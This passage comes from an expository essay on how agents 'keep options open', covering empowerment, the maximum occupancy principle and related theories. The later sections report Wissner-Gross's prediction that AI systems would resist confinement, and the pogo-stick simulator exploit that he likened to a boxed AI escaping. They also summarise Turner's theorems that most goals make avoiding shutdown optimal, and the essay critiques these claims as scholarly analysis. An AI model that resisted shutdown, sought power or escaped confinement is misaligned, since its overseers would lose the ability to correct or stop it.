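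The score also depends on what counts as a different result. If the agent can read the dial only to the nearest thousand settings, its 20 bits fall to 10. Klyubin and colleagues count only differences that the agent's own sensors can detect. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) objects that if someone else defines the states, an agent that maximises empowerment may just specialise in the quirks of that description. This is the reference machine problem in another form, because describing dials in more detail raises the score for controlling them.

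An agent may also be wrong about how much control it has. For example, someone pressing a disconnected button at a pedestrian crossing may think they are controlling the traffic. *Active Inference* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the control an environment allows, the control an agent believes it has, and what the agent can actually do.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz, Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues proposed a closer relative of causal path entropy, the maximum occupancy principle, and published it in *Nature Communications* in 2024. Their agents try to keep both their actions and their surroundings varied for as long as possible. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives the value of a state as the expected total of

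γ^t [α H(action) + β H(next state)]

over all future steps *t*. H(action) is the entropy of the agent's choice in its current state, and H(next state) is the remaining uncertainty about what happens once it has chosen. The numbers α and β set how much each kind of variety counts. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count a little less.

Weighting the two kinds of entropy separately, with α and β, addresses the problem of the faulty buttons. When α and β are both 1, one press in the 90 per cent room is worth 1.47 bits, equal to its path entropy. With β = 0, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used by default, only the choice of button counts, so the value is 1 bit whatever the wiring. With β = −1, the value is 0.53 bits, which equals empowerment in this example. Kiefer notes that a negative β approximates empowerment in general but departs from the spirit of the principle.

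The principle also changes which futures the agent considers. The causal entropic force averages over random pushes, whereas a maximum occupancy agent plans assuming it will keep acting sensibly. It can walk straight across a narrow bridge that random walkers would fall off, giving up some variety for a few steps so that it can wander freely on the other side.

An agent following the maximum occupancy principle still needs a reason to prefer one state to another. If every state offered the same actions and none were fatal, an agent with β = 0 would choose at random forever. Its apparent goals come from states in which it has fewer choices, above all death, where it has only one "action" and so no entropy. Death is one of Kappen's exceptions, a boundary that removes future paths. The maximum occupancy principle makes that boundary explicit in the theory.

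### Two food sources and an uncertain agent

The original version assumed that the agent could see everything relevant. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, by Manolis Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, extended it to agents that have to estimate what they can't see. Their agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It can store up to 30 units of energy. Each step uses one unit, a meal restores 15, and at zero the agent can no longer move. At each step, an empty source has a 20 per cent chance of refilling, and in the simplest version a full one has the same chance of emptying. The agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it, so elsewhere it relies on a probability that it updates with Bayes' rule.

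The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the future variety it expects after that action. If Q is 3 higher for stepping toward food than for stepping away, the agent steps toward food about 20 times as often. When it had more than 15 units of energy, it wandered widely and often switched between the two food sources, but with less energy it behaved more predictably and headed for food.

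Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the maximum occupancy agent with one based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents seek observations that are preferred and unambiguous. When they set the active inference agent's randomness so that the two agents had similar lifespans and acted about equally randomly, the maximum occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. An empowerment agent stayed near one source. It looked only five steps ahead and the corners are eight steps apart, so it couldn't take the other source into account. A longer horizon would have required too much computation.

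These results show that an agent can keep itself alive without any reward for eating, but not that it does so better than the other agents. The active inference agent lived longer at less random settings, and travelling around is close to what the maximum occupancy agent is built to maximise. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say that their agent has no parameter to tune, but they chose β = 0, a discount and a definition of death.

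### Why death has to be dull

Kiefer mainly objects to that definition. In the simulations, nothing varies after death, but a real body decomposes, and its molecules can then be arranged in far more ways than those of a living animal. An agent that simply maximised entropy should therefore find death attractive. A maximum occupancy agent avoids death only because someone has already divided the world into the agent's actions and everything else.

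With β = 0, the agent gets no reward for the decay of its body, which answers the objection within the model. But Kiefer argues that setting up the model this way already assumes a self to preserve. The objection is more serious for causal path entropy, which doesn't treat the agent's actions separately. The force could push a crow toward death or away from it, depending on whether the modeller tracks the crow's position or its molecules.

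Kiefer proposes that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy all maximise entropy under a constraint. Empowerment rewards varied observations, provided the agent's actions control them. Active inference favours varied states, provided the observations stay close to what the agent expects as a living thing. Maximum occupancy implicitly requires the agent to go on existing. Kiefer offers a conceptual argument without experiments, but identifies something the 2013 formula lacks, a constraint that distinguishes an animal with many options from a puff of smoke.

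### Groups of agents

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (Mann and Garnett, 2014) applied path entropy to groups, such as a shoal of fish choosing which way to swim. In its simplest example, eight agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four possible futures and the other to one, but nobody knows which is which. Mann and Garnett assume that each agent is equally likely to end up in any of the five futures, so each agent chooses the door with four futures with probability 4/5. Whichever door that is, there is a 17 per cent chance that all eight choose the same one. If each agent tossed a coin, the chance would be under 1 per cent.

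They then let the unknown futures branch at random and asked how one agent should respond to those that have already chosen. If no branch can die out, and A agents have chosen the first door and B the second, the next agent chooses the first with probability

(A + 1) / (A + B + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Solomonoff also derived it, because both calculations average over an unknown proportion that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. When branches often die out, the first agent's choice almost determines the outcome for everyone.

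Mann and Garnett ran no new experiment, but they point to studies in which ants, fish and people respond to the proportion of others making a choice. Other studies find a less gradual response. In their model, the agents choose independently in either arrangement of the doors, and the extra agreement appears only when the modeller averages over both. Real fish that can't see the futures would have to copy each other to get the same result. Mann and Garnett suggest that such copying rules evolved, and they see "no clear reason" why an individual should want more path entropy. Their paper therefore treats the force as a description of an observer's ignorance. This avoids the question of what pushes the fish, but it also means that predicting shoals successfully wouldn't show that fish keep their options open.

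*Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) restates the 2013 formulas but simulates a different model, in which agents walk at random on a square grid and stop while they are touching at least two others. The agents form long chains, which connect opposite sides of the grid once agents fill about 46 per cent of the squares. Agents placed at random and left there would have to fill about 59 per cent of the squares to do the same.

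Andrecut attributes the chains to an attractive entropic force, on the evidence that the entropy of the patterns around empty squares peaks at the same 46 per cent. But no agent estimates its future paths, and the stopping rule explains the chains more simply, because wanderers that bump into a cluster tend to stay there. The result neither supports nor repairs the 2013 proposal.

### An aim or a means?

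Most of this work treats keeping options open as a means to some other end. Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a guide to survival where evolution hasn't yet supplied a more specific drive such as hunger. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) similarly argues that an agent with more empowerment has more ways to keep itself intact. The maximum occupancy principle instead holds that animals eat and stay alive so that they can go on doing varied things.

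The two views make different predictions about someone who knows what they want. If options are a means, their value comes from uncertainty about what you will need later, so a diner who is certain to order soup loses nothing when the restaurant removes the other 49 dishes from the menu. If options are an aim in themselves, the diner has lost something and should be willing to pay a little to get the dishes back. People sometimes pay for choices they never use, and young animals play when they have nothing obvious to gain, so the second view isn't absurd. But it doesn't easily explain why someone would ordinarily choose the soup, eat it and be satisfied.

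Some agents also gain options without seeking them. In *Active Inference*, a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze was designed to seek cheese and avoid electric shocks. Its empowerment rose as it explored because understanding the maze gave it more control, even though its objective did not reward empowerment.

Another way to treat options as a means is to count the goals they would serve. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines a person's power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, and proposes that AI systems should increase it. Unlike channel capacity, this definition accounts for what people know and expect. But it doesn't remove the problem of the dial unless someone decides that few people will ever want a particular setting.

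### Does control come before intelligence?

Treating options as the aim, Wissner-Gross suggested to Gizmodo in 2013 that intelligence might emerge from the effort to control all possible futures. Science fiction usually has a machine become intelligent first and then decide to take over the world, and he said "we may have gotten the order of dependence all wrong". He also predicted that AI systems would resist confinement. In an early simulation, an agent on a pogo stick had found a way of bouncing that broke the program, which he compared to an AI trying to break out of a box. He didn't think conflict was inevitable, since his two discs had cooperated when that opened up more futures.

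The pogo stick shows that a program searching for high scores can exploit a mistake in its simulator. Programs with ordinary goals do this too, so the pogo stick is weak evidence that searching for open futures produces intelligence.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, reaches a related conclusion from the opposite direction, starting with agents that already have a goal and pursue it perfectly. It proves that, in certain environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose an agent can be switched off at once or stay on and then choose one of three rooms, where it will remain. A goal assigns a different value to each of the four outcomes. Four values can be assigned in 24 ways, and being switched off gets the highest value in six of them. In the other 18, the agent does best by staying on. If the values are random numbers between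 0 and 1, the best of the three rooms is worth 3/4 on average, while being switched off is worth 1/2. The paper defines power in roughly this way, as the average value an agent can achieve across many goals.

The theorems assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which one it is in. The larger set of options must also contain a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping outcomes turns goals that favour the smaller set into goals that favour the larger. Results that count final outcomes, as in this example, also require a patient agent, because an impatient one may take whichever outcome is closest.

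"Most goals" means most ways of rearranging the values, but engineers and training methods don't choose goals by shuffling values. An agent built to switch itself off after each task has a goal that is one of the six exceptions. The theorems describe optimal behaviour, whereas a trained system may be far from optimal or may not pursue a fixed reward. They give a reason to expect capable agents to resist being switched off under many goals, but not the probability that a particular system will.

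Turner's results also don't support Wissner-Gross's claim that intelligence emerges from keeping options open. Turner's agents are already perfect planners, and they keep options open because one of those options will serve their goal. Once they reach the best room, they can stay there forever and stop keeping other options open.

### Joining AIXI to empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) connect this line of work to Solomonoff's in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They argue that AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-seeking agent, also maximises empowerment. If so, an agent built on Solomonoff's prior would seek control for its own sake as well as for reward.

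Their argument uses Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues described in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every possible plan. As it learns, its predictions approach the behaviour of an optimal agent. Hayashi and Takahashi measure the remaining gap with D, which is zero when the two match. They then use "variational" empowerment, an estimate that researchers substitute when the exact value is too hard to calculate, and show that

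estimated empowerment = true empowerment − D

Under suitable conditions D shrinks to zero as the agent learns, so the estimate rises to its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent has maximised empowerment, and that this explains why it would seek power.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an agent is in a room where its true empowerment is 1 bit and D is 0.6, so its estimate is 0.4. Learning raises the estimate to 1 bit, but the true value doesn't change. The argument gives no reason for the agent to move to the room next door, where it would have 5 bits. Now suppose AIXI is in a cell with one button, where its empowerment is zero. If it knows that the cell gives a reward of 1 in every cycle and that a hall with 32 buttons never gives more than 0.5, it will stay in the cell.

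Hayashi and Takahashi's definition of an outcome creates a further problem. They measure the information between the agent's actions and its later history, but they include the actions in that history. Anyone who reads the history can therefore tell what the agent did, whether or not it had any effect. In the room with the useless buttons, this version of empowerment would be 1 bit instead of zero, which removes the advantage that empowerment had over path entropy.

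They also contrast their account with Turner's. They write that if two regions offer the same short-term reward, an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would prefer the region with more control. But AIXI adds up reward over its whole lifetime, so it would already prefer that region if the extra control was likely to lead to more reward later. That is the instrumental explanation they wanted to go beyond. The paper is purely theoretical. It shows that Self-AIXI's formula contains a term that also appears in a formula for empowerment, a much weaker link than its title suggests.

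### Bits per joule

Two papers from 2026 return to thermodynamics but don't propose a force toward open futures. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) measure an agent's energy efficiency by the information it learns about its environment per joule and by its empowerment per joule. They say they aren't offering a universal intelligence score.

By Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of memory at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. At room temperature, a machine that reuses its memory can therefore store at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ new bits per joule of heat. Takahashi and Hayashi compare this limit with two language models trained on the same text, with 410 million and one billion parameters. The larger model needs 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token (a word or part of a word), which saves 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training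 it took roughly 4.4 billion joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule.

That number depends on the choice of test. With two billion tokens, the same pair of models would score 0.2. The calculation also has to include the energy used to prepare blank memory. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that if this energy is left out, an agent can copy any amount of information into blank memory while giving off almost no heat, so its efficiency has no limit.

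Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, defines intelligence as the capacity of a system with limited resources to acquire, compress and use internal structure that helps it predict, control and recover. The word "useful" is meant to exclude crystals, flames and hurricanes, which also create order. In a small example, one bit of an observation determines which action keeps an agent safe, and another bit is irrelevant. One learner stores only the relevant bit, another stores both, and a third stores only the irrelevant bit.

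| Learner | Bits stored | Useful bits | Minimum energy, in units of *k*T ln 2 | Success in varied environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Memorises everything | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.54 |
| Memorises the noise | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0.00 |

The first two learners do equally well in training, but the second often fails when the environment contains more irrelevant detail. The energy figures come from counting how many bits each design must erase, not from measuring a device. Djordjevic keeps learning efficiency separate from capability, because a fully trained system that has stopped learning would otherwise score zero.

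This definition handles the noisy room better than path entropy does, and the dial better than empowerment does, because neither random lamps nor a pointless display helps an agent stay safe. It does this by requiring someone to specify what counts as safety or success. Djordjevic accepts that this standard is "not something derived from physics alone", whereas Wissner-Gross and Freer had hoped to do without one.
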